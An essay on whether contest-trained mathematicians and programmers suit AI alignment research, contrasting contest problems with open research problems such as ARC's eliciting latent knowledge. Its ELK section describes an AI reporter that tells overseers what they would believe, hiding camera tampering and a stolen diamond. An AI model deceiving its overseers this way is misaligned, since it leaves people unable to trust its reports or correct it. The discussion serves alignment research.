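# Competition Training and Problem-Finding in AI Alignment Research

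## The claim that contest skill is the wrong skill for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because engineers train a language model on text, examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training can leave the model with habits nobody asked for, some of which appear only in situations the developers never tried. Alignment researchers work on problems without known answers. One might spend a month building scenarios that give a model an incentive to deceive the people overseeing it, and another might spend years on a mathematical definition of an agent that accepts correction.

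Some alignment researchers first attracted notice in school and university contests in mathematics, programming or physics. A contest problem has a time limit, a fixed statement, a known solution and an agreed way to mark answers. A good contest record appeals to recruiters because it is public, numerical and hard to fake. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, doubted in 2022 that money could buy great alignment work from "legible geniuses" in other fields. A more specific worry about contest winners is that they have proved they can solve problems someone else has stated, while alignment may depend more on deciding what the problem is.

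### The contests and their clocks

A common complaint about contests is that they reward quickness. How far that is true depends on the contest.

The AMC 10 and AMC 12, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for school students, are among the fastest of the well-known contest formats. According to MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025), students get 75 minutes for 25 multiple-choice questions, or three minutes each, with no calculator. They mark a letter for each answer, and nobody reads their reasoning. A student who could solve all 25 in two hours will probably score lower than one who can solve 20 in the time allowed.

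The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for national teams of school students, is much slower. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants work alone on three problems a day for two consecutive days, with four and a half hours each day, an average of ninety minutes a problem. They write full solutions, which markers score from zero to seven, and finishing early earns no extra points. A contestant who spends a whole session on a single problem still receives at least an honourable mention if the solution gets all seven points.

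The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, also asks for written solutions but allows less time for them. According to Gallian's history of the contest, from 1962 students sat two three-hour sessions of six questions each, or half an hour a question. The questions are hard enough that the median score is often zero out of 120, according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* (2025). A student who scores zero did not get far enough into any of the twelve problems to earn a point, which is different from being slow at routine work.

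That format changes this year. Colorado Mesa University's *The Putnam Competition* lists four ninety-minute sessions of three problems each, and Emory University (2026) gives December 5 as the date of the exam. The total time and average time per problem stay the same, but a student can no longer spend up to three hours on one problem. Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* reports that the MAA made the change because it expects AI to threaten the contest's security.

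Programming contests differ in how they treat time. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three university students share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. Judges rank teams by the number of problems solved and then by the least total time. The time for a solved problem runs from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus twenty minutes for each earlier rejected attempt. A team that solves a problem at minute 70 after two rejected attempts therefore adds 110 minutes to its total. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the school-level equivalent, has no such rule. Its contestants work alone, with five hours for three tasks on each of two days. They may submit up to 50 attempts at a task, and under the rules of the IOI (2025) their best result on each part counts, however late it came. Their programs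 still have to run fast, because code that exceeds the time limit on a test scores nothing for that test.

The complaint about quickness fits the AMC and the ICPC well but the IMO rather badly. It still has some force there, because students can have to pass a fast round to reach a slow one. MAA describes the AMC 10 as the first step towards the American IMO team, so a student who is poor at three-minute questions may never sit a ninety-minute one. Even the slowest of these contests also ends after ten hours of work.

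The objection is less about speed than about the fact that somebody has written down and solved contest problems beforehand. Countries that propose problems for the IMO are expected to send solutions with them, and a jury approves the marking schemes before the contest. ICPC judges solve every problem before the finals. If a team thinks a statement is ambiguous, it can ask for a clarification, which the judges issue if they agree. An unclear problem at a contest is the organisers' mistake, but research often starts with one.

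### Stated problems and problems nobody has stated

Jacob Getzels, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave names to this difference by sorting problems into presented, discovered and created ones. A presented problem comes to the solver already formulated by someone else, such as finding the area of a given triangle. A discovered problem already exists, but the solver has to notice it unprompted, as when someone sees that a chatbot keeps agreeing with its users' mistakes and asks why. A created problem does not exist until somebody invents it. edCircuit's *Connecting Creativity and Problem Finding & Solving* gives Sudoku as an example, since nobody was trying to solve those puzzles before Howard Garns devised them. Getzels also thought that discovering or creating a problem was often a greater achievement than solving a presented one.

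For a contestant, every contest problem is a presented problem. The mathematicians who propose IMO problems do a fair amount of creating, since proposals have to be new, but a student's contest record doesn't measure that skill.

In *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, Root-Bernstein also distinguishes problem finding, which is picking out the most important and tractable problems among many, from problem invention, which is seeing important and tractable problems where other people see none. Alignment seems to need both. Here "problem-finding" covers both, and means noticing, choosing and formulating a problem before anyone has stated it. There is some evidence that it matters over a career. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes an experiment by Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi in which art students with a problem-finding style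 did better after graduation.

Finding and solving problems overlap, though. Root-Bernstein points out that the better defined a problem is, the closer one is to solving it and the more obvious the criteria for judging an answer. Formulating a problem well is therefore part of solving it. Finding a problem that is "tractable," in his word, also takes experience with solving, because someone who has never solved hard problems will have trouble guessing which ones can be solved. The psychologist Reed, revisiting a 1973 paper by his former collaborator Herbert Simon, notes that the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems is one of degree. Designing a house is near the ill-structured end, since the architect starts with no specific criterion for testing a proposed design. Contest problems are close to the other end, and much research falls in between.

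### A field without agreed puzzles

The other half of the argument comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, a mature science works under a paradigm, an achievement that practitioners accept as a model, together with the concepts, methods and standards that come with it. Most scientists spend most of their careers on what he called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. A jigsaw has a solution, and if someone fails to finish it, we blame the person rather than the jigsaw. Similarly, a paradigm lets scientists choose problems that they can assume have solutions, as long as they take the paradigm for granted.

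Kuhn acknowledged that limiting research to puzzles with assured solutions leaves out much of what people care about. He thought a cure for cancer or a design for lasting peace might not be a puzzle, because it might have no solution. Before a field has its first paradigm, even ordinary research lacks that assurance. Rival schools each build from their own foundations and disagree about which facts need explaining, as they did in the study of light before Newton. Alignment researchers call this stage preparadigmatic.

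A contest resembles normal science, except that the normal scientist assumes a solution exists, while the contestant knows that someone has already found one and that it can be found in the time allowed.

Many people in alignment think their field is preparadigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (mathematical theories of idealised reasoning and acting systems), explains the label in *Pre-paradigmatic* by the lack of any generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses the APA's definition of a preparadigmatic science as one with no consensus yet about the true nature of its subject matter or how to approach it. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, a trained reader can look at a new theorem, recognise its type and form a fair idea of its worth,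 whereas two alignment researchers can read the same result and disagree about whether it is progress.

Dovetail adds the qualification that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but lack a paradigm for dealing with them. The group therefore frames many of its research problems as a search for definitions. Researchers know roughly what worries them, but they haven't yet stated those worries in a form that would settle what counts as an answer.

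In *Conversation about paradigms*, an online discussion, one participant complains that people call alignment preparadigmatic without any precise shared meaning, and that most of them do not seem to have read Kuhn. He also doubts that the field should aim to become paradigmatic, and would prefer that it be able to build a paradigm, watch it fail and build another, repeatedly. Other critics within the field argue that Kuhn's stages rest on the case studies in his own book, and that he was mostly describing sciences that aim at discovery. Alignment aims to build a very capable AI system that is good for people, so it may be closer to engineering, where a working method can matter more than a shared theory.

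Developments in AI have sharpened this dispute. Researchers now have capable models to experiment on, which has made interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, an experimental subject. Someone who looks mainly at that work may conclude that parts of alignment already have good puzzles to work on. Others accept that current methods work on current models but expect them to fail on far more capable ones, so they think the difficult problem-finding is still ahead, even if the field looks orderly today.

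### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case against contest skill runs as follows.

1. Contests select people for solving stated problems, and train them to do it.
2. That ability is largely distinct from problem-finding.
3. Alignment is held back mainly by a shortage of problem-finding.
4. So contest-trained people suit alignment poorly.

Step 1 is true of the exam, but preparing for it takes years and may teach other things. Evan Chen makes this case in *Lessons from math olympiads*, drawing on his experience as a contestant and coach. He says contestants learn patience, and also when to abandon a problem that another fifty hours would not solve. Many have to design their own training because their teachers cannot help at that level. His most surprising claim is that contests teach people to think about things that are not well defined, such as when a technique is likely to work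 or how to tell whether they are making progress on a problem. Contestants have to develop a feel for these because no formal rule covers them.

Chen has an obvious stake in the matter, and he does not argue that olympiads prepare people for research; he thinks nobody should judge them by that. Still, judging one's own progress without a rule sounds a lot like a skill an alignment researcher needs. The vagueness he describes, though, concerns only how to reach the answer. The problem statement already fixes what would count as an answer, which is frequently missing in alignment.

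Step 2 is a claim about psychology, and it depends heavily on the word "largely". To solve a hard olympiad problem, a contestant often has to think of an intermediate question that the exam didn't ask, which is a small piece of problem-finding inside a presented problem. Only evidence about people can settle whether this carries over to choosing a research question, which may have no answer and which nobody will mark.

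Step 3 depends on the dispute over Kuhn, and it may well be true of some parts of alignment and false of others. A group that is still looking for definitions almost necessarily lacks good formulations. A team that already has a trusted test for some bad behaviour, and wants to reduce how often it occurs, mostly needs people who can solve a problem that is already defined. The balance can also shift over time, as later groups work on solving the problems that earlier groups formulated.

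As stated, step 4 does not follow from the other three. Suppose that one applicant in ten is a strong problem-finder, and that the proportion is the same among olympiad medallists. An organisation that hires a hundred medallists then gets about ten strong problem-finders, as many as it would expect if it ignored medals, and it also gets a hundred strong solvers. If the two abilities are merely unrelated, a medal is no evidence about problem-finding, so it is not a mark against an applicant.

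To show that a contest-trained person suits alignment worse than a similar person without the medals, the critic needs the further premise that the training does harm or that contests attract people whose dispositions do. Years of problems with guaranteed solutions might make someone impatient with questions that may have none, or draw them towards the part of alignment that can be stated most cleanly. But this premise is a stronger claim than step 2 and needs its own evidence.

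The conclusion can also be read as a claim about the field, which requires much weaker assumptions. Even if every contest-trained researcher were good at the job, the field could suffer from recruiting too many people in the same way. In the example of the hundred hires, suppose the organisation could recognise problem-finders directly, and forty of the hundred were strong at problem-finding instead of ten. By relying on medals, it would have missed thirty of them. The field may also lose variety if people with similar training tend to favour similar approaches, and this matters because nobody in a preparadigmatic field knows which approach will turn out to be right.

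The two readings call for different remedies. If the problem is with individual medallists, recruiters should discount a contest record or even hold it against an applicant. If the problem is the mix of people in the field, recruiters should keep hiring medallists and also open other routes for people whose ability doesn't show up in contest scores. A medallist who does excellent alignment research is a counterexample to any strict version of the claim about individuals, but not to the claim about the mix, because a field could contain dozens of such people and still be short of problem-finders.

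## What a contest problem and an alignment problem each demand

How well contest skill carries over to alignment research depends partly on how similar the two kinds of work are. Working through one problem of each kind shows most of the differences.

### A contest problem

The last problem of the 1988 IMO concerns positive whole numbers a and b for which ab + 1 divides a² + b² exactly. Contestants had to prove that the quotient is always a perfect square. If a is 8 and b is 2, for example, a² + b² is 68, ab + 1 is 17, and the quotient is 4, which is 2². Most pairs don't qualify, such as 3 and 2, which give 13/7.

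No number of examples can prove the claim, because the next one might be an exception. The proof starts with any qualifying pair and finds a smaller pair with the same quotient, then repeats the step until the quotient is easy to read off.

Call the quotient k, and let a be at least as large as b. Then a² + b² = k(ab + 1). Now keep b and k fixed and replace a with an unknown x, which gives a quadratic equation:

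x² − kbx + (b² − k) = 0

One solution is x = a. The two solutions add up to kb and multiply to b² − k, so the other solution, c, equals both kb − a and (b² − k)/a.

1. c is a whole number, because kb − a is.
2. c is smaller than b, because (b² − k)/a is less than b²/a, and b²/a is at most b.
3. c is not negative. Since c solves the equation, c² + b² = k(cb + 1). The left side is positive, so cb + 1 must be positive too, and it would not be if c were −1 or less.

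So b and c form a smaller pair with the same quotient k. If c is above zero, the same step works on the new pair. Whole numbers can't keep shrinking without going below zero, so the smaller number eventually reaches 0. The pair d and 0 has the quotient d²/1, so k = d², a perfect square. For example, 30 and 8 have the quotient 964/241 = 4. The step gives 4 × 8 − 30 = 2, so the next pair is 8 and 2. Then 4 × 2 − 8 = 0, so the last pair is 2 and 0, with quotient 2² = 4.

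This solution uses only school algebra, but the problem was extremely hard. Arthur Engel, who wrote a book on contest problems, recalled that none of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve it. The committee then sent it to four of the country's leading number theorists, who also failed to solve it in six hours. Eleven of the 268 contestants the IMO lists for that year got full marks on it. The hard part is thinking to use the quadratic's other root, which nothing in the question suggests. Mathematicians had used the trick since at least 1879, but it became familiar in olympiads only because of this problem.

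### An alignment problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work. It sets out a problem they considered central to alignment. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond and has so many sensors and devices that no person can work out how to operate them all, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to look good.

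The video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the model has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, even though nobody watching could tell. This is its latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it. If the people in charge could ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

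A natural proposal is to train on easy questions. Developers give the model a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. They let a weak AI operate the vault, so people can be sure what happened each time, and train the reporter to answer correctly in those cases. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow. This is reasonable because the model has already worked out what is going on in the vault, and the simplest way to answer may be to translate that into words.

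Christiano and colleagues reply by describing two reporters that the training might produce. The *direct translator* reports where the diamond is according to the predictor, and the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. In the training cases people always know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. The training data therefore gives developers no reason to expect the honest one. When a more capable AI hides a theft from the cameras, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The problem is worse if people made mistakes when labelling the training data, since the human simulator would copy the mistakes and score higher than the direct translator.

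Proposed fixes have similar problems. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others watching, and labels what really happened. Those labels rule out a reporter that copies the watchers, but not one that reasons about the video as well as any human could. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. Another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center's prize contest, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or faked. But *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could then vary its answers at random among the possibilities a human would consider consistent with the video.

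### Six differences

Everyone who attempted Problem 6 knew that it had a solution, so a contestant who had got nowhere after two hours could infer that the approach was wrong and look for another. Nobody knows whether eliciting latent knowledge has a solution, so a researcher who has been stuck for a year can't tell whether the approach is bad or the task is impossible. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In 2026, after returning to run ARC, Christiano estimated that it had about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are broader than the diamond problem, so the estimate is only a rough guide to its odds.

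The statement of Problem 6 is two short sentences approved by a jury, whereas the people working on the alignment problem also had to write its statement, and others are still rewriting it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the field had lacked a precise formal framework for the problem, and propose one based on causal influence diagrams, which map what causes what around a decision-maker. They had to settle points that the 2021 report left open, such as whether "latent" means hidden from the AI or from the people asking. They also had to assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If an AI's model of the world contained nothing corresponding to "diamond", it's unclear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

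Contestants also know roughly which tools they will need. *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem* (Second Thoughts, 2024) records a former US team member's attempt at a recent IMO problem and lists the tools he used at each stage, including trying small examples, proof by contradiction and looking for a quantity that can only go down. The proof above also uses the last of these. He says there is nothing mysterious about these skills. People have approached the diamond problem with probability theory, causal diagrams and methods for studying the inside of neural networks, but the right tool may be none of these.

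A patient reader can check the proof of Problem 6 in a few minutes. For the diamond problem, ARC uses a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. The breaker has to show that the model understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it had the information to know this. The game therefore gives a fairly clear way to show that a method fails, but no comparable way to show that one works. Christiano and colleagues would regard a method that nobody has broken yet as ready for testing, not as a solution.

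Contestants had four and a half hours for Problem 6 and two other problems, while the diamond problem is nearly five years old. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes an AI built to predict rather than to pursue goals, still treats the diamond problem as a serious challenge to any safety argument that rests on an AI being honest. The paper claims that the proposed design partly mitigates one aspect of it.

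The last difference is how noisy the evidence is. A proof involves no measurement, and a counterexample can quickly refute a wrong guess in a contest. The former contestant at Second Thoughts suspected that 1 must always turn up most often in the sequence he was studying, until a single new example showed him that it needn't. Experiments on language models are noisier because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next, but researchers can often deal with that by running more trials. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help with the diamond, because the honest and dishonest reporters score identically in training and the scores can't show developers which one they have.

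The diamond problem and Problem 6 are both near the extreme, and Problem 6 was much harder than most contest problems. A team that measures and tries to reduce how often a chatbot flatters its users gets a result within days and can compare it with last week's. The six differences are much smaller for that team than for ARC, although whoever designed the measurement had to decide what counts as flattery.

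### Yudkowsky on geniuses and feedback

These differences matter for recruitment because they affect the feedback loop, the process by which a researcher learns whether a piece of work was right. The loop is tight in a contest because the answer comes quickly and clearly. Yudkowsky's remark about "legible geniuses" comes from point 40 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. The list is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

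He gives three reasons for doubting people who proved themselves in fields with tight feedback loops. They might not do equally great work without them. They also chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack whatever rare quality this work requires. He concludes that paying such people $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the funders. He would have more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who did good work.

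His argument concerns established talents from other fields, but if it works at all, it should also apply to medallists, who proved their talent in about the tightest feedback loops there are. The reason about choosing a visible field might apply to an adult who chose a career for its prizes, but it fits medallists badly, since a fourteen-year-old may enter a contest because a teacher suggested it. The reason about rarity applies to every applicant, with or without medals.

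The remaining claim, that such people might not do as well without quick feedback, is a conjecture about whether their skills transfer, and Yudkowsky gives no examples to support it. He also concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely than a random person to make core contributions. Point 40 is therefore a much better argument against trying to buy results than against hiring medallists.

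The part about recognising good work is harder to dismiss. In point 38, Yudkowsky argues that the field cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, and that most people in it pick problems on which they can appear to succeed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a similar complaint about what he calls streetlighting, which is working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. MIRI's abridged version of the list, last updated in May 2025, drops point 40 but keeps the claim about recognising progress.

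That claim also makes point 40 hard to test. If almost nobody can recognise good alignment work, almost nobody can observe whether people with legible talents do it worse than others. Yudkowsky thinks he can recognise it, so he doesn't face this problem. Someone who doubts his judgement has no agreed record to check and must rely on evidence from other fields.

### Generating ideas and judging them

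In 2025 Simon Skade, who writes about alignment, distinguished between generating ideas and judging them, a distinction that helps locate the difficulty Yudkowsky has in mind. In Problem 6 the hard part is thinking to use the other solution of the quadratic. A few lines of algebra then show whether the idea works, so contestants need comparatively little judgement about which ideas are good. In the diamond problem, proposals are fairly easy to come up with, and much of the work is finding out what is wrong with them.

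Contests also train some of the judging, not just the generating. The breaker in ARC's game judges a proposal by constructing a case in which it fails, and contestants do the same all the time when they test a conjecture. The move from the operator who labels his own tricks to the reporter that defeats him would fit in a combinatorics problem. Christiano and colleagues chose to look for methods that work in the worst case partly because this lets them iterate quickly on very simple examples instead of waiting for experiments.

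ARC's game doesn't help researchers judge whether a problem is worth solving. A breaker can show that a proposal doesn't solve the diamond problem but can't show that solving it would make powerful AI safe. Christiano and colleagues argue that a solution would help a great deal. Someone who disagreed would have to point to some other danger or argue that powerful AI won't resemble the vault, and neither side could settle the matter with a counterexample.

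Skade also raised the question of Terence Tao, who is a hard case for both sides. Tao was about thirteen when he competed for Australia at the IMO in Canberra. According to the IMO's results, he won a gold medal with 34 points out of 42 but got only one point out of seven on Problem 6. He later became one of the world's leading research mathematicians, so that one point is no guide to his ability. Few people would doubt that Tao could generate ideas about alignment, but it is less clear whether he could tell which ones were good.

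Tao's career shows excellent judgement in mathematics. This is some evidence that he would also have good judgement in alignment, and better evidence than a medal, because choosing research problems in mathematics takes judgement too. But a proof eventually settles whether a mathematical idea worked, so he could find out many times that his judgement had been wrong. Yudkowsky doubts that such judgement would carry over to a field without that correction, and Tao's record in mathematics can't show whether it would.

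If the two abilities are separate, a research group may not need both in every person. ARC's builder and breaker can be different people, and someone who generates brilliant ideas but has poor judgement could still be valuable alongside a colleague who reliably spots flaws. But the group then has to identify that colleague, which again requires recognising good work.

### Turning research into well-posed problems

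An optimist could reply that alignment already contains many well-posed subproblems, whose statements make clear what would count as a solution, and that good formulation can turn the rest into well-posed problems too. If so, people who are good at solving stated problems will have plenty to do, and the field needs only enough problem-finders to supply them.

The Alignment Research Center's history supports much of this. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), one of its researchers reports the center's fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022, and credits most of it to a more specific goal. The goal is to estimate a neural network's average behavior, including how often it does something catastrophic, at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in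 a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Even this problem took more than one attempt to formulate. ARC's first version claimed, roughly, that for every network there is a short explanation of its structure from which an algorithm can estimate the average output as accurately as sampling would in the same time. But the "explanation" could contain the answer, so a contestant given that version could have earned full marks with a useless solution. ARC repaired it by requiring the algorithm to do well on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that writing down one number no longer helps. The statement still isn't fully formal, because it requires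 the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't defined exactly. It means roughly that the algorithm uses the network's structure instead of relying on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's researchers think they agree well enough on what counts.

Once the goal was in this form, other people could work on it. The Alignment Research Center's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the estimation work as easy to divide among academics, each taking a kind of computation they already know well. The center has also partnered with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, to run a public competition on one version of the problem. A single formulation has therefore given many people something to solve, as the optimistic reply predicts.

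These are still not contest problems. Formulating a problem fixes its statement and usually makes an answer easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that a solution exists or that anyone will find it in a reasonable time. A mathematician who takes on a new kind of network is doing ordinary research and may fail. The reply makes alignment look more like mathematical research than an olympiad, so it favours medallists only to the extent that they do well in such research.

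The formal version of the diamond problem gives a more mixed result. Friedl and colleagues needed nine definitions before they could prove their main theorem. It covers training methods that do not favor any one agent among those that make the best choice, by the standard of the training, in every situation the training covers. If the people or systems checking the answers never make a mistake during training but would make one in some situation outside it, such a method may produce an agent that gives the answers its checkers would accept instead of the honest ones. The theorem essentially formalizes the human simulator from 2021.

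The theorem shows only that these methods can't guarantee honesty, so the problem may still be solvable. A method that also looked at the model's internal workings might avoid this limit, but Friedl and colleagues leave that to future work and offer no solution. They made the problem well-posed partly by assuming that the AI and its developers share the same variables, although the 2021 report had already identified a mismatch between the two as a crucial part of the difficulty. Someone could solve the formal version completely and still not know what to do about an AI whose concepts were unlike ours.

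ARC's overview contains a similar warning. It reports that within months, handling real-world data went from a problem nobody at ARC knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. Other parts of the agenda have not progressed this way. The overview calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part, partly because few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field. Another part, mechanistic anomaly detection, would check whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced this idea with the diamond example, as a way to tell whether the diamond really stays in the vault or only appears to. According to the overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on understanding why models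 perform well.

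## What mathematicians say about contests and research

The problems ARC has stated precisely are still research problems, so the closest guide to how medallists might do at them is mathematics, where people have gone from competitive examinations into research for well over a century. Several of them have written about the change. They make several different complaints about contests, though readers tend to quote them as if they all made the same one, that contests aren't real mathematics. Some of these complaints are much more relevant to alignment than others.

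### Hardy on the Tripos

*The Case Against the Mathematical Tripos* (1926), the number theorist G. H. Hardy's presidential address to the Mathematical Association, is one of the best-known attacks. It called for the abolition of the Tripos, Cambridge University's honours examination in mathematics. Until 1910 the university published the results in order of merit, and the top student was called the Senior Wrangler. Hardy had sat both parts of the examination, set papers for it and served as secretary of the committee that ended the ranking.

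Hardy thought ordinary examinations were a good test of industry and understanding, roughly up to the level of a decent second-class degree, but he objected to examinations that try to measure originality. He argued that the only test of originality in mathematics is to do original work, which nobody can ask of a 22-year-old in an examination hall. Such an examination therefore becomes a kind of game, and teaching for it becomes training in tricks. In his student days, he said, an undergraduate could win the highest honours without meeting any of the ideas that dominated modern mathematics.

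This argument is about what the training crowds out, so it applies less to olympiads, which don't set a university's syllabus. Hardy's best story is also evidence against his argument. A friend of his, later a Senior Wrangler, realised as an undergraduate that Tripos mathematics was not quite the real thing. He decided to prepare for the exam as hard as he could and put off his mathematical education for two years. He later earned a very high reputation in research, and Hardy admitted that events had justified the plan in every detail. By 1926 Hardy also conceded that the Tripos did little harm to the strongest students, who could do well without much special preparation. He still worried about slightly weaker students, who spent hours on old papers to turn a comfortable second into a marginal first.

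Hardy also said that in the university appointments he had taken part in, the electors relied on personal knowledge and private recommendations, and looked at examination records only to confirm that an apparently weak candidate was weak. Alignment organisations could treat contest records the same way, but they would need referees who can recognise good alignment work, and Yudkowsky thinks there are hardly any.

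### Wiles on scale and novelty

Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, spoke to contestants at the closing ceremony of the IMO in Washington on 13 July 2001, which about 500 students attended (Clay Mathematics Institute, *2001 IMO address by Andrew Wiles*). He told them that professional mathematics differs from contests in scale and novelty. He compared contests to a sprint and research to a marathon, because a real theorem can take months or years and calls for a new kind of stamina. He also said that someone creating new mathematics doesn't know for sure what to prove, or whether it is true.

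Novelty in this sense also made the diamond problem very different from Problem 6. Wiles welcomed the contestants to mathematics and warned them that its real challenges were still ahead, but he never told them that they would be bad at research.

Researchers also have to choose their problems. Math with Bad Drawings' *Three Rules for Tackling a World Famous Math Problem* (2017) describes a talk where someone asked Wiles how to start on a question such as whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers like 6, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors). He advised against trying. He had worked on Fermat's theorem as a child because he loved it, but when he became a professional he thought doing so was irresponsible. This kind of judgement is part of research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth the time. Contestants practise judging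 approaches but not questions, because a jury has already chosen the questions.

Fields medallist Timothy Gowers thinks judgement about which problems to pursue matters more than speed. In *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a collection of quotations posted on LessWrong, he says that every year or two an undergraduate arrives at Cambridge who can solve in minutes problems that take most people, including the teachers, several hours. These students are not always the most successful researchers, and he doesn't count Andrew Wiles among these fast solvers. Besides patience and luck, he says, Wiles needed strategic ability, which includes picking problems that are likely to be fruitful and knowing when to give up a line of thought. Gowers adds that this ability can accompany extreme quickness but doesn't always. His view is close to the claim that solving problems and finding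 them are largely distinct abilities.

### Thurston on quickness and discouragement

The geometer William Thurston, another Fields medallist, was writing mainly about school contests when he complained in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that they emphasise being quick at the expense of being deep and thoughtful. He also said they favour puzzles with a hidden trick over realistic problems that need a systematic and persistent approach. The school leagues he described give teams about an hour for several problems, but his complaint about tricks also applies to the slower IMO, as Problem 6 shows.

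*Mathematical Competitions and Olympiads* (2015), an essay in Russian, says that contests use artificial problems because fairness requires them. One of its two examples asks for the 100th digit after the decimal point of (√5 + 2)¹⁰⁰⁰. The solution is to add (2 − √5)¹⁰⁰⁰. When both powers are expanded, the terms containing √5 cancel, so the sum is a whole number. The added number is positive but has more than 600 zeros after its decimal point, so the original number is just below a whole number and its 100th digit is 9.

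The other problem asks for a proof that 2 + 3√3 is not a sum of squares of numbers of the form α + β√3, where α and β are rational. If it were, the equation would stay true when you replaced √3 with −√3 throughout. A sum of squares would then equal 2 − 3√3, which is negative, so no such sum exists.

Both solutions use the same idea, so someone who has solved one problem will find the other much easier. Instructive problems are therefore awkward for contests, because their difficulty depends on what each contestant already knows. Artificial problems that need fairly standard techniques put contestants on a more equal footing. If the essay is right, a medal is better evidence of command of a shared set of techniques than of mathematical depth.

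Tanya Khovanova, an IMO gold medallist who works with school students on research, stopped liking competitions for a different reason. In *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026) she recalls that before the internet, organisers in different countries could reuse a good idea. Now someone posts the solution within an hour, so every problem has to be new, and she thinks it is hard to keep designing elegant ones. She also expects training for speed to lose value as computers do more of the calculation.

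Thurston worried more about the people who don't win. He called contests fun and educational for those who succeed, but thought they spread the idea that people either have the genes for mathematics or don't. He compared them to spelling bees. A state champion may have no talent for writing, and some fine writers can't spell, so if everyone confused spelling with writing, he argued, many potential writers would give up for no reason.

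Cathy O'Neil's experience, in mathbabe's *Math contests kind of suck* (2011), supports his view. She was neither good nor bad on her high school team, felt bad about it constantly, and at times doubted that she could become a mathematician. Computational Complexity's *Seventh Grade Math Contest* (2018) describes its writer's opposite experience. He was an unexceptional pupil in the standard track of a New Jersey school in 1975 until he scored twice as many points as anyone else on the test that picked the school's entrant for a state contest. The school then changed his courses. A field that recruits through contests will miss people like O'Neil but also find some whom their schools overlooked.

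### Grothendieck and Tao on what talent can lack

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry, gives the account closest to the worry about alignment. In *Récoltes et Semailles*, Grothendieck (1986) remembers meeting many people who were more brilliant than he was and who picked up new ideas as if at play, while he felt clumsy. Most of them became distinguished mathematicians, but thirty or thirty-five years later he judged that their mark on mathematics was not very profound. Their work was often beautiful, but it stayed within a context that others had set out and that they had no wish to disturb. He thought they had lost what he called the capacity to be alone.

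If quick people are content with the framework they are given, they may do badly in a preparadigmatic field. But Grothendieck doesn't blame contests for this. He mentions them only to say that he was never the kind of bright student who wins them. He was also judging his peers by the standard of the most original mathematics, which few people in any group would meet.

Terence Tao's remarks are milder, and not all of them are about contests. In a 2003 interview he said only that young people should expect the profession to differ from their idea of it. As a child, he thought mathematicians computed digits of pi, or perhaps devised and solved olympiad-style problems. In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Tao (2007) warned that great talent can be a handicap. People who find solutions too easily may not learn to work hard, ask dumb questions or widen their range, and may never develop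 the patience that truly difficult problems need. He added that professional mathematics, unlike competitions, is not a sport, because it aims to increase understanding.

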